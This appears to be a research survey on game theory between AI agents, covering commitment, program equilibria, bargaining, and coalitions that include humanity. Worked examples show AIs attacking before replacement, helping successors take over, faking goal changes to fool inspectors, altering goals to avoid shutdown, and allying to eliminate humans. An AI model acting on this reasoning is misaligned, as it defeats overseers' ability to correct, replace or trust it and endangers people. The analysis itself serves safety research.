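Developers also have good reason to keep an AI's goals changeable, since they need to be able to retrain B if it turns out to have a dangerous flaw. But the easier B is to correct, the less A can rely on B's present goals. Patell and Guest consider AIs that would refuse to help build any successor without the same guarantees. Such AIs might reassure a rival, but their developers would find it harder to correct mistakes, and someone could use the same technique to make bad goals permanent.

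### Acting before replacement

An AI that expects its developers to replace it may decide to act while it can. Suppose B holds 0.4 of the pool and would expect to get 0.35 from a surprise attack on A, so it would normally keep the peace. But B's developers plan to replace it soon, and B gives a weight of 0.1 to the time before the replacement and 0.9 to the time after. If B values a chip it holds itself at 1 and a chip its successor holds at v, peace is worth 0.04 + 0.36v to B.

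If winning A's chips would let B escape replacement, attacking is still worth 0.35 to B. B therefore attacks if v is below about 0.86, so it may attack even if its successor would share most of B's goals. If the fight couldn't prevent the replacement, B wouldn't have this reason to attack, because the successor would inherit whatever B won. A may therefore be at risk of attack from B just before the replacement and from the successor just after it.

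A successor that shares an AI's goals is a danger of another kind, because the AI may help it to take over. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover*, an undated proposal about humans facing AIs, suggests making sure that successive generations don't want the same things. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* combines this with payment for AIs that cooperate. In its model, an AI cooperates if

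C × P > (T − C) × D

where C is the value of the payment to the AI, T is the value to it of a takeover by AIs, P is the chance that humans stay in control even if it works against them, and D is how much its disloyalty would raise the chance of a takeover.

Suppose P is 0.8, D is 0.1 and C is 0.05. If the AI's successors share its goals, T is 1. Cooperation then scores 0.04 and helping the successors scores 0.095, so the AI helps them. If the successors have different goals and T falls to 0.2, cooperation still scores 0.04 but helping them scores 0.015, so the AI takes the payment.

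Developers might produce this variety by changing a model's architecture or the order of its training data, while still trying to align every generation with human goals. According to the proposal, there may be no easy way to do this. The task a model learns may shape its goals far more than its architecture or data order does.

The method also suits only AIs too weak to seize power themselves. Suppose an AI has a 30 per cent chance of taking over now, while its successor will have a 50 per cent chance. If they share goals, waiting is worth 0.5 and acting now is worth 0.3, so the AI waits. If it values the successor's victory at only 0.2, waiting is worth 0.1, and the AI does better to act now unless it is offered a good enough payment to wait. If A and B are rival AIs, varied successors would also make B's future goals harder for A to predict.

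### Changing one's own goals to win trust

An AI that can rewrite itself might reassure a rival by changing its own goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that wants only paperclips and whose programmers are considering switching it off. It could promise to look after them, but they know it would break the promise once it was safe. So it changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. They let it run, and it makes more paperclips than it would have otherwise.

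The AI can achieve more by changing its goals than by changing only its behavior, because the programmers respond to what it wants as well as to what it does. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to hold in most such cases. The AI must expect that adopting new goals will serve its old ones better, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least partly.

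With the earlier numbers, B gets 0.25 if A attacks and 0.4 if A leaves it alone. Suppose B could prevent an attack by coming to care about A's proofs and spending part of its chips on them. This is worthwhile by B's original goals as long as it spends less than 37.5 per cent of its chips on the proofs.

Pretending to change its goal would take fewer of B's resources, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge. If B really changes and uses 10 per cent of its chips on proofs, its old goal gets 0.36. If B fakes the change, its old goal gets 0.4 when A is fooled and 0.25 when A finds out and attacks. Faking is better unless A's chance of finding out is above 27 per cent. If the change would use 30 per cent of B's chips, that threshold rises to 80 per cent. Larger concessions therefore need better inspection before A can believe them, and inspectors can't yet read a modern AI's goals that reliably.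 A trained model may also have no separate list of goals to edit, so B might have to retrain itself without being sure of the result.

A real change might not last, either. B could hide a program that later restored its old goals, and after the change, even B might not know it was there. A third party could also demand another change. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI each adopt both goals equally. A stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their shared goals the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips. The original paperclip AI could have protected itself with a rule against any change that was bad by its original goals. But a partner that knew about this rule would trust it less, because its original goals could still block a change.

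The ability to change goals can weaken ordinary reasons for honesty. An agent that betrays a partner usually loses its reputation, but an AI that could win back trust by changing its goals would lose less. Partners would therefore have less reason to rely on its reputation. Once such changes are possible, an AI that refuses to make one also looks suspicious.

Changing its goals could benefit an AI without making it a better partner. For example, an AI could bargain harder by visibly coming to hate any share below 80 per cent. Two AIs that both did this would never reach a deal.

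The argument applies best to AIs that need each other. An AI far stronger than the others has little reason to change its goals to please them, though its goals are the ones they would most like to see change. At the other extreme, Miller and colleagues describe many equally advanced AIs competing so fiercely that any small disadvantage is fatal. Each gradually gives up its original goals to attract allies, until nearly all of them care mainly about whatever helps them survive. They might even end up with almost the same goals, but that would make cooperation easier only where they wanted the same result, such as more paperclips in the universe. If each cared most about its own survival, they would still compete for resources.

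## Commitments and disclosure between AI agents

Many of the fights in the earlier examples happen because an agent, like a government, can't bind itself to keep a promise. AIs might be better at binding themselves. Clifton suggests they could let rivals inspect copies of them until the rivals understood their commitments, or build a successor designed to carry out a treaty.

### Programs that read each other's code

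In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, A and B each get −1 if both hold back and −2 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Suppose A and B instead each submit a program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing.

Suppose both agents submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, attack." The two copies hold back, so each agent gets −1. If B submits anything else, A's program attacks and B gets at most −2. If only one agent switches programs, it can't gain, so peace is an equilibrium, although mutual attack was the only equilibrium of the original game. B no longer gains by attacking because it can't change what its program does without also changing what A's program does.

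The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium in 2004, though other writers had described the same program in the 1980s. He also proved that programs can support any outcome that leaves each agent at least as well off as it would be if the other did its worst. Programs therefore make good deals possible without determining which deal the agents will reach, and some of the possible deals are very unequal. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, also a computer scientist, gives the example of one player who cooperates 60 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates. If A is the first player, A averages −0.6 and B averages −1.8 with the payoffs above. B accepts because it would get −2 by refusing.

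Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that changing a comment in the code is enough to make two such programs attack each other. Rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, attack; otherwise, hold back" has the same effect, even though its meaning hasn't changed. Two companies that built their AIs separately would almost never produce identical code.

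### Proofs and simulations

A better program would respond to what its opponent will do, however the opponent's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which holds back only if it can prove that its opponent will hold back against it. If FairBot's proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

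The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, because each program's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb resolves this circularity. It states that if a proof system can prove, about a given statement, "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then the system can prove that statement.

1. Take the statement "both programs hold back".
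2. If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and hold back, which would make the statement true. The proof system can establish this from the code.
3. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof.
4. Both programs find it, and both hold back.

A real program can't search for ever, but the argument still works if both programs check every proof up to a sufficient length.

A program does worse if it holds back unless it can prove that the other will attack. The same reasoning, with the two actions swapped, shows that two copies of this program will prove that both attack, so both do. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that it also loses to a program that attacks unless it can prove the other will hold back, because the first program holds back while the second attacks.

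FairBot does not attack an opponent that always holds back, even though attacking it would be safe. Barasz and colleagues considered this a flaw and designed PrudentBot, which holds back only if it can also prove that its opponent would attack a program that always attacks. PrudentBot holds back against FairBot and copies of itself, but it attacks opponents that always hold back. An AI that could not or would not retaliate would therefore be at greater risk from PrudentBot than from FairBot.

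Modern AIs may not be able to use proofs, because it can be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do. The alternative is to run the other program and see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the opponent does.

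When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations continues until one program randomly holds back. Every program further up the chain copies this, so both agents hold back. The chain contains 19 simulations on average when ε is 5 per cent, and 99 when ε is 1 per cent. Against a program that always attacks, this one holds back only 5 per cent of the time when ε is 5 per cent. The attacker then gets −1.9 on average, worse than the −1 it would get by cooperating.

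*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that simulation-based and proof-based programs can also cooperate with each other, so agents whose developers chose different methods might still avoid conflict. With three or more agents, each simulation can start several others, and the chain may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine when they all stop. It also proves that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that exact matching can.

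### What an inspection has to reveal

All these programs need accurate information about their opponents. Duclaux and colleagues considered agents that see only part of each other's code. They proved that if each agent can change what its program does without changing what the other sees, the possible outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both attack.

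Testing may not be enough to show that a rival won't attack. If agent A tests agent B in a thousand staged situations, B could behave well in all of them and still attack in a real one. Simulations have the same weakness if B can tell when it is in one. B must also show that the code it has shared is the code that controls its weapons, and A cannot confirm this by reading the code.

Language models can already read simple strategies fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models are much better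 at programming, but these strategies were short scripts, which are far easier to read than the billions of numbers in a neural network.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

A strong agent may hide its strength because proving it would also reveal a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that reveal private information only to a rival that has committed not to misuse it.

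Their example is a country that can't let inspectors assess its army without also showing them its weak point. B can likewise be unable to let A assess its strength without revealing a weak point. In the earlier gamble, when B was equally likely to be weak or strong, A demanded 0.9 of the pool, which a weak B accepted and a strong B refused.

Now suppose B also has a security flaw in one of two systems. If A attacks the right system, A gains 0.2 and B loses 0.3. If A attacks the wrong one, A loses 0.3, so it won't guess. A strong B that opened itself to inspection would reveal where the flaw is along with its strength. Even if A then offered B 0.6 of the pool, A would use the flaw and leave B with 0.3. B can expect 0.5 from a fight, so a strong B stays silent and fights.

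With conditional disclosure, B's program shows A everything only if A's program is already bound not to exploit the flaw and to accept a specific division for each type of B. The table gives one such deal, with A's payoff first.

| | Without the deal | With the deal |
|---|---|---|
| B is weak | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.85, 0.15 |
| B is strong | 0.30, 0.50 (fight) | 0.45, 0.55 |
| Average | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.65, 0.35 |

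Both types of B gain. A gets slightly less than before when B is weak, but A has to agree before it knows B's type, and on average it gains too.

Because A sees B's real strength before conceding anything, A avoids the problem that Baliga and Sjöström found, in which any offer good enough for a strong B also attracts a weak one. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that every efficient outcome can be an equilibrium, provided each agent does at least as well as it would if the others punished it. An outcome is efficient if no alternative is better for everyone.

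They also wrote a version that runs as a program, using Oesterheld's trick of sometimes cooperating unconditionally. This makes the program slightly exploitable. A cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest payoff in the game if ε is 1 per cent, and at most about 23 per cent if ε is 10 per cent.

But an agent that reads B's code to check its commitments may also be able to read B's secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies could read each other completely, but the box would let out only what their commitments allowed and would delete its contents if a copy tried to send anything more. No mediator would have to judge the dispute, but both agents would have to trust the box. Neither today's AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough for the full scheme, which DiGiovanni and Clifton describe as an ideal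 for researchers to work towards.

### Merging into one successor

Two agents could also stop being rivals through a value handshake, in which they build or become a successor AI whose goal is a compromise between theirs, and give it their resources. This could avert a preventive attack. In the earlier example, A attacked because B could not credibly promise to leave it more than 0.4 of the pool after B's data centre opened. If they merged before then, the successor could keep using 0.55 of the pool for proofs, because there would be no separate B with a reason to demand more.

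The wording of the shared goal affects how the successor divides resources. Suppose A and B want 60% of the chips to go to proofs and 40% to proteins, and each chip yields the same amount of either. If they told the successor to maximise 0.6 × proofs + 0.4 × proteins, it would use every chip for proofs, since each proof counts for more than each protein. They would get the division they wanted by telling it to maximise x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4, where x is the share of chips used for proofs, because this is highest when x is 0.6.

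In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch found that when agents with different beliefs merge, an efficient merged agent has to give more weight over time to whichever party's beliefs better predict what it observes.

Suppose A thinks a new chip design has an 80 per cent chance of working, and B thinks it has a 20 per cent chance. Both would prefer a successor that gives A's goal 0.8 of the pool if the design works and 0.2 if it fails, with the rest going to B's goal, over one that always gives each goal half. A expects its goal to get 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the pool. B expects the same share for its own goal, because it thinks the design will probably fail.

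The rule multiplies each party's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose the weights start equal, and A gave the design a 0.8 chance of working while B gave it 0.2. If the design works, A's weight becomes four times B's. If A wins a second bet like this, the ratio becomes sixteen to one. A party that predicts badly can lose almost all its influence. It agreed to the deal because it expected to win, but after losing it would want to leave, so the successor has to be impossible to take apart.

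Building the successor is risky too. Each agent has to check that the other hasn't hidden a loophole in the design or held back weapons. If one hands over its resources first, the other can keep its own and attack. They could transfer resources in small steps so that neither gains much by cheating at any one step, but the last weapons may be the hardest to give up.

### Why early AIs may lack these abilities

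Clifton gives three reasons why problems with commitment and secrecy might still lead AIs to fight. First, making themselves transparent could take too long. If agent A would need three months to design a successor that agent B could read, and B could use that time to pull ahead, A might stay opaque. Second, AIs may learn to start a destructive conflict before they learn to inspect a rival or redesign themselves. During that period, they might handle these problems no better than people do. Third, some agents may be too complicated to describe briefly. The only way to learn how willing a vast AI civilisation is to fight might be to run simulations of it that need a lot of computing power.

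The first two problems might go away as AIs improve, but that improvement could be dangerous. Clifton warns that somewhat more credible commitments may encourage agents to make more threats. Suppose B can threaten to fight unless A gives up another tenth of the pool. B gains 0.1 if A gives in and loses 0.1 if it has to carry out the threat, so threatening is worthwhile only if A gives in more than half the time.

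| Chance that A gives in | Does B make the threat? | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | no | 0 |
| 60% | yes | 40% |
| 99% | yes | 1% |

B's threats are most dangerous when A partly believes them. If A doubts them, B doesn't make them, and if A believes them completely, they almost never lead to a fight, though A loses part of its share. AIs that are gradually getting better at committing themselves to carry out threats would have to pass through this stage of partial belief.

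### The race to commit first

Even perfect credibility leaves the agents with the problem of choosing the same deal. Suppose A and B would normally settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but each can insist on an extra 0.05. If both insist, they fight. A's payoff comes first:

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| A insists | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.30 |

In the game that game theorists call Chicken, each agent wants to insist if the other yields, and to yield if the other insists. If A visibly binds itself to insist before B has decided, B does best to yield. Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself first.

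This creates what the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo called a commitment race. A would like to check whether B has already committed, but B may commit while A is checking. If A thinks there is less than a 50 per cent chance that B has committed to insisting, it does better to commit at once than to yield. If both reason this way, they both commit and fight, although each predicted sensibly and wanted to avoid a fight. An agent may even prefer not to check, because a rival that knows the agent will check and adapt has more reason to commit first.

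Conditional commitments can reduce the danger. A could bind itself to insist unless B has done the same, in which case A accepts 0.6. Clifton describes a hierarchy of such rules, in which agents whose commitments clash at one level try to resolve the clash with a procedure at the next. This helps only if the agents included compatible procedures before they committed, and an agent that committed hastily may not have included one.

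### Different ideas of a fair split

An agent may refuse a deal even if it isn't seeking more than its fair share. Torges points out in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that agents can have reasonable but incompatible ideas of fairness. They may also have committed to rejecting unfair offers so that others can't exploit them. An AI could acquire such a commitment through competitive training or by imitating people, without anyone choosing it.

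Suppose agents A and B could fight over a pool worth 1, with the winner taking all of it. A would win 60 per cent of the time, and the damage from fighting would be 0.15 for A and 0.05 for B, so a fight is worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B. A thinks each side should get a share equal to its chance of winning, which gives A 0.60 and B 0.40. B thinks they should split equally the 0.20 they save by not fighting, which gives A 0.55 and B 0.45. Either division is better for both than fighting. But if each agent rejects anything less than its own idea of a fair share, their demands add up to 1.05, so they fight and lose 0.20 over a difference of 0.05.

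People also differ in what they offer each other. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other can accept or reject the offer, but rejection leaves both with nothing. Torges cites research in which average offers by Western university students were usually between 42 and 48 per cent, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Some studies also found that people cooperated less with people from other cultures than with their own group. Torges treats this as weak evidence because distrust of strangers could explain it just as well as different ideas of fairness.

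More intelligent AIs wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Any rule for choosing between the two divisions favours either A or B, so the agents would have to bargain over the rule, and then over how to choose that rule. They might reason their way to a rule both could accept, but developers can't count on training to produce agents that do.

Clifton cites a proposal by Yudkowsky to limit the damage, in which B sometimes accepts an offer it considers unfair, but not often enough for A to profit from making it. If A demands 0.60, B accepts slightly less than two-thirds of the time and otherwise fights. A then expects just under 0.55, which is less than it would get by asking for what B considers fair. The agents still avoid fighting most of the time, and A has no reason to exaggerate its idea of fairness.

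Agents can also agree without a shared theory of fairness if one option stands out to both. Schelling called such an option a focal point. Two people trying to meet in a city without contacting each other may both go to the main station, and two armies may stop at a river. Goldstein argues that humans and AIs may lack shared focal points, which would make it harder for them to coordinate on limits to a war. Two AIs trained on much the same human writing might find the same options obvious. But Torges notes that even the same training procedure can produce incompatible bargaining rules because of random differences at the start.

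Torges thinks developers may be better placed to agree on a bargaining rule than the AIs they build. The developers don't yet know which rule would favour them, so they have less reason to hold out for one, and all of them would gain by avoiding a catastrophic fight. They could train their systems to bargain in compatible ways or build one system together. This is most likely to work before they learn who is ahead.

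### Making a clash less harmful

If agents can't be sure of avoiding a clash, they can try to make it less destructive. In 2021, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a method called a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and none worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties would otherwise have behaved, so they don't have to agree on how likely a clash is.

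If each agent in the Chicken game above insists half the time, they fight in a quarter of cases, and on average A gets 0.575 and B gets 0.375. They could agree that if both insist, a simulated fight with the same odds will decide who gets the whole pool. This is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B.

Simply replacing the real fight would change how A and B bargain. Neither would have a reason to yield, so both would always insist, and A would get 0.60 on average. A would reject the plan if it had expected B to yield and give it 0.65.

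In a safe Pareto improvement, A and B each hand the decision to a representative that treats a simulated fight as if it were as bad as a real one, so the representatives insist and yield as often as A and B would have. The outcome changes only when both insist. The fight is then simulated instead of real, and A gets 0.60 instead of 0.50 while B gets 0.40 instead of 0.30. If each insists half the time, the average payoffs rise to 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B.

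The method depends on several assumptions:

- The representatives must bargain exactly as the agents would have bargained with a real fight at stake.
- Each agent must be able to inspect the other's representative. If A secretly told its own that a simulated fight was harmless, it would always insist, and A's average would rise from 0.60 to 0.625 at B's expense.
- The loser of the simulated fight must be bound to accept the result.

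Clifton notes that this version requires a strong ability to make commitments and disclose information, so the early AIs that need it most may not be able to use it.

A related idea, the surrogate goal, is meant to limit the harm from threats. Developers could build an AI that responds to a threat to simulate clouds, which harms nobody, exactly as it would to a threat against something its overseer values. A rival that wanted concessions could then threaten to simulate clouds and expect the same response. If the threat failed and the rival carried it out, the overseer would lose nothing. This works only if the rival believes the AI will give in as readily to the cloud threat, and if the AI does not become easier to threaten overall.

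A and B would also have to agree on what replaces the fight. They could settle a clash by giving A 0.65 and B 0.35. Both would prefer this split to fighting, and A would argue for it over the simulation. If they failed to agree, they would still face the original game, with its one-in-four chance of a fight.

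## Coalitions among three or more agents

If A and B bind themselves not to fight each other, they may become more dangerous to a third agent, C. Of the wars between 1823 and 2003 with more than 1,000 casualties, 40 per cent involved more than two countries, according to *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (Jackson and Nei, 2014).

The presence of a third agent can make peace between two others easier. Suppose A and B can divide a pool worth 1 or fight for all of it. A wins 60 per cent of fights, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. C leaves the pool alone while A and B are at peace, but if they fight, there is a 30 per cent chance that C overpowers the exhausted winner and takes the pool. A fight is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.32 to A and 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.18 to B, so both prefer peace if A's share is between 0.32 and 0.82. Without C, that range is only 0.5 to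 0.7. But C has a reason to set A and B against each other, because a fight gives it a 30 per cent chance of taking the whole pool.

C could also join one side, in which case the danger comes after victory, when the winners may fight among themselves. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union defeated Germany together in 1945, and within a few years the Soviet Union and its former allies were preparing for war with each other.

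### When the winners can turn on each other

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008). Their players are people competing for power in a country whose institutions can't enforce political promises. The rules are simple:

- Each player has a fixed amount of power.
- Any group with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone else.
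- The survivors share the country's resources in proportion to their power.
- The survivors can't bind themselves to stop there. Any group with more than half of the remaining power can eliminate the rest in turn.

Suppose three agents have powers 3, 4 and 5, and a group wins if it has more than half the total power. The total is 12, so a group needs more than 6. No agent has that much alone, but any two do.

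| Winning pair | Combined power | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 4 eliminates 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 | 5 eliminates 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 5 eliminates 4 |

If any two of the three agents eliminated the third, the stronger of the pair would have more than half of what remained and could then eliminate the weaker. The weaker agent expects this and refuses to join, so nobody attacks and all three survive.

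If a fourth agent with power 10 arrives, the total rises to 22, and a group needs more than 11. The original three have 12 between them and already know they are safe from one another, so they eliminate the newcomer. It can't save itself by finding allies. Even in a group with the agents with powers 4 and 5, it would have 10 of the group's 19 and could eliminate both afterwards, so they have no reason to trust it.

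The newcomer would be safer if it were weaker. If it could visibly reduce its power to 4.5, the agents with powers 3 and 4 would prefer it as a partner to the agent with power 5, and together they would eliminate that agent instead. The three partners would be safe from one another, and the agent with power 3 would get 3/11.5 of the resources instead of 3/12.

When the agents are almost equally powerful, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on are stable. A group of four is unstable because any three members can eliminate the fourth and then remain stable as a group of three. This can't happen in a group of seven, because three members are too few to win, and a winning group of four, five or six would then break up.

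### What the result depends on

The case for attacking depends heavily on the assumption that the larger group always wins. Suppose instead that a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total power, so the three agents, with 12 of the 22 units of power, have a 12/22 chance of beating the newcomer. In peace, the agent with power 3 gets 3/22 of the resources. If it joins the attack, it has a 12/22 chance of getting 3/12 of them, which is also worth 3/22 on average. The same is true for its two partners, so none of the three gains on average from attacking, even if fighting does no damage. Any damage makes attacking worse than peace.

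In the model, attackers also lose nothing by fighting. If the three were certain to win, they would still gain from a fight that destroyed less than about 45 per cent of the resources. The model therefore applies best to agents that can be nearly sure of winning together, and much less well to agents in an even contest.

Acemoglu and his co-authors also assume that each survivor's power stays fixed, but an AI that captures a rival's chips becomes stronger. If the agent with power 5 seized more than 6 of the newcomer's 10 units, it would hold more than half of the total and could eliminate its allies. Its allies should therefore join the attack only if they can be confident of getting enough of the captured chips to prevent this. The agent with power 5 could also eliminate the agents with powers 3 and 4 if they lost more than 2 units between them while it stayed out of the fighting, so each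 agent has a reason to let the others fight.

The most important assumption for AIs is that no agent can make a binding promise. If the agents with powers 3 and 4 could bind themselves not to attack each other, they could safely eliminate the one with power 5. So binding promises, which might keep the peace between two AIs, could end a peace among three that depended on mistrust.

A binding treaty among all three would protect everyone, but any two could do better with a separate deal. If the agents with powers 3 and 4 planned to split everything equally, the third could offer one of them 60 per cent. The agent left out could then make a better offer to one of the other two, and so on. The bidding would end as soon as any two agents made a binding deal, so each agent would have a reason to hurry.

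### Alliances with and without trade

Jackson and Nei modelled countries that can form many overlapping alliances. A country can attack together with any of its allies, and the target's remaining allies defend it. The attackers win if their combined strength is more than γ times the defenders' strength, so a γ above 1 means defence has the advantage. Each alliance is a small burden, so a country drops any that it doesn't need for its safety.

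A network of alliances is stable in this model if no country is open to a successful attack, no two countries could make such an attack possible by forming a new alliance, and no country can safely drop an alliance it has.

If five countries are arranged in a ring, with each allied to its two neighbours, the network can't be stable. If countries 3 and 5 also form an alliance, country 3 can lead all the others, including country 1's two allies, in an attack on country 1. The network could be stable only if country 1 could hold off all four alone, but then it wouldn't need its allies and would drop them.

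Jackson and Nei proved that the same conflict arises in every network of three or more countries that has any alliances. The only arrangement that can be stable is one with no alliances, and it is stable only if every country can hold off any two others by itself.

Three equally strong countries are never safe in Jackson and Nei's model unless defence has a large advantage, though three nearly equal agents are safe in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model. Jackson and Nei's countries consider what they would gain from a conquest, but not whether their ally would attack them next. AIs that plan further ahead would have more reason for restraint, unless they could bind themselves to spare their allies.

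Trade can make alliances stable for two reasons. Countries keep alliances for the sake of trade even when they don't need them for defence, which gives each country more defenders. A country also loses trade if it helps to conquer a partner. In Jackson and Nei's version with identical countries, each country wants d trading partners. If half the spoils of conquering a country are worth no more than the trade an attacker would lose with it, any network in which every country has d partners is stable when γ is at least (d + 1)/(d − 1). This threshold is 2 when each country has three partners and about 1.22 when each has ten.

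Even with trade, this guarantee holds only if defence has some advantage over attack, and attack may have the advantage if AIs fight mainly by breaking into each other's systems. Trading partners must also be hard to replace, because an AI that could copy a defeated rival's skills would lose little by ending their trade.

The history of alliances since 1816 fits the model. From 1816 to 1950, a country had about 2.5 alliances on average, and an alliance had a 70 per cent chance of still existing five years later. After 1950, the average rose to about 10.5 and the chance of lasting another five years to 95 per cent. Wars per pair of countries fell by about 90 per cent between 1820–1959 and 1960–2000, while world trade grew quickly. Nuclear weapons arrived around the same time, but Jackson and Nei argue that these weapons alone can't explain the pattern. If every country had them, the model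 would predict no alliances, but alliances became more common.

Wars became less common as trade grew, but this is weak evidence that trade caused the peace, as Jackson and Nei acknowledge, because incomes and the number of democracies also rose. In their data from 1950 to 2000, countries that traded more with their allies fought less, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between countries. They also cite a 2008 study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, which found that two countries were less likely to have a military dispute when they traded more with each other, and more likely to have one when they traded more with everyone else. A country or an AI with many other trading partners may have less to lose by fighting one of them.

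### Would misaligned AIs unite against humans?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He expected them to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. His argument needs three premises:

1. The AIs can make reliable agreements with one another, and people can't take part because they can't judge what a superintelligence's code will do.
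2. The AIs are strong enough together to defeat humanity.
3. Each AI gets more by dividing humanity's resources with the other AIs than by including humanity in the deal.

Skeptics argue that AIs misaligned with humans are probably misaligned with one another too. Two AIs that both want all the chips are rivals, and not being human doesn't give them a common goal. Clever people could band together against everyone else, but they don't, because they have no particular loyalty to one another. An AI might do better by siding with humans, who control power stations and chip factories and could pay for its help. Some AIs may also be partly aligned, and could form a coalition with humans that others would want to join.

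We can test these arguments with the coalition model by treating humanity as a single agent facing three AIs with powers 3, 4 and 5, and assuming that nobody can make binding promises. If more than one stable group could win, agents form the one with the least total power, because it gives each member the largest share.

| Humanity's power | Who survives |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | the three AIs |
| 2 | humanity and the AIs with powers 3 and 4 |
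| 4.5 | humanity and the AIs with powers 3 and 4 |
| 6 | the three AIs |
| 10 | the three AIs |
| 13 | humanity |

When humanity has power 10, the AIs unite to eliminate it, even though they share no goals and can't make promises to one another. Each knows that if it helped humans win, the humans would be strong enough to shut it down afterwards.

But the AIs don't always unite. When humanity has power 2, two of them would rather ally with humans than with the strongest AI, because humans ask for a smaller share and are strong enough to stop either partner from dominating the other. This counts against the third premise, because an AI that wants a larger share has most to gain by leaving out the strongest party. Humans lose this protection if their power falls below 1, because the AI with power 4 could then eliminate both of its partners, so the AI with power 3 would no longer join.

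The result changes if AIs can make binding promises to each other. With humanity at power 2, the AIs with powers 3 and 5 together hold 8 of the total 14. If they could bind themselves to spare each other, they could eliminate humanity and the remaining AI. Yudkowsky's first premise therefore matters more than whether the AIs have similar goals. Binding promises also put some AIs at risk, since a group that can exclude humans can also exclude a weaker AI.

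*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* gives reasons to doubt that premise. AIs may not have explicit utility functions that they could merge, and reading another AI's code may be about as useful as looking at a person's brain scan. Similar training might give AIs similar aims, but people resemble one another even more and still fight. These objections are good for AIs like today's but weaker for superintelligences, which might be able to understand or redesign themselves in ways that people can't.

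Humans could also try to make their own promises more believable. If humanity has power 10 and allies with the AI that has power 3, the alliance would hold 13 of the total of 22. The AI would have reason to join if it could be sure that humans wouldn't eliminate it later. The contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose might help provide that assurance. In the model, this assurance is especially valuable while humans are the strongest party, because AIs have most reason to fear them then.

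Colonial history offers some support for both views. Britain and France fought each other in North America, each with indigenous allies, but in 1900 eight foreign powers, several of them rivals, sent a joint force into China. Even where the colonisers fought each other, the protection this gave could be temporary. After Britain drove France out of most of North America in 1763, many indigenous nations could no longer play one empire against the other, which in the model's terms meant they could no longer tip the balance.

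*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) compares people's position with that of cats. Cats are good at getting people to feed them and often to pay for their medical care. But people also cooperate to spay cats, and cats have no way to influence that decision. A weak party can therefore benefit from a stronger one and still have no influence over decisions that affect it deeply.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that humanity acts as one agent. Governments and companies are rivals too, so a war could have both humans and AIs on each side. Jackson and Nei looked at 95 wars in which at least one side had three or more countries, and found none in which two groups of fully allied countries fought each other. Alliances between states usually overlap too much to form two such separate groups. If alliances among humans and AIs overlapped similarly, a war of all AIs against all humans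 would be less likely, though people could still suffer badly in a war between mixed coalitions.

### Are several AGIs safer than one?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that people would be safer with several AGIs than with one. Suppose each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth of them will share those values. Humans might also have some influence as members of a larger coalition, as small states sometimes do.

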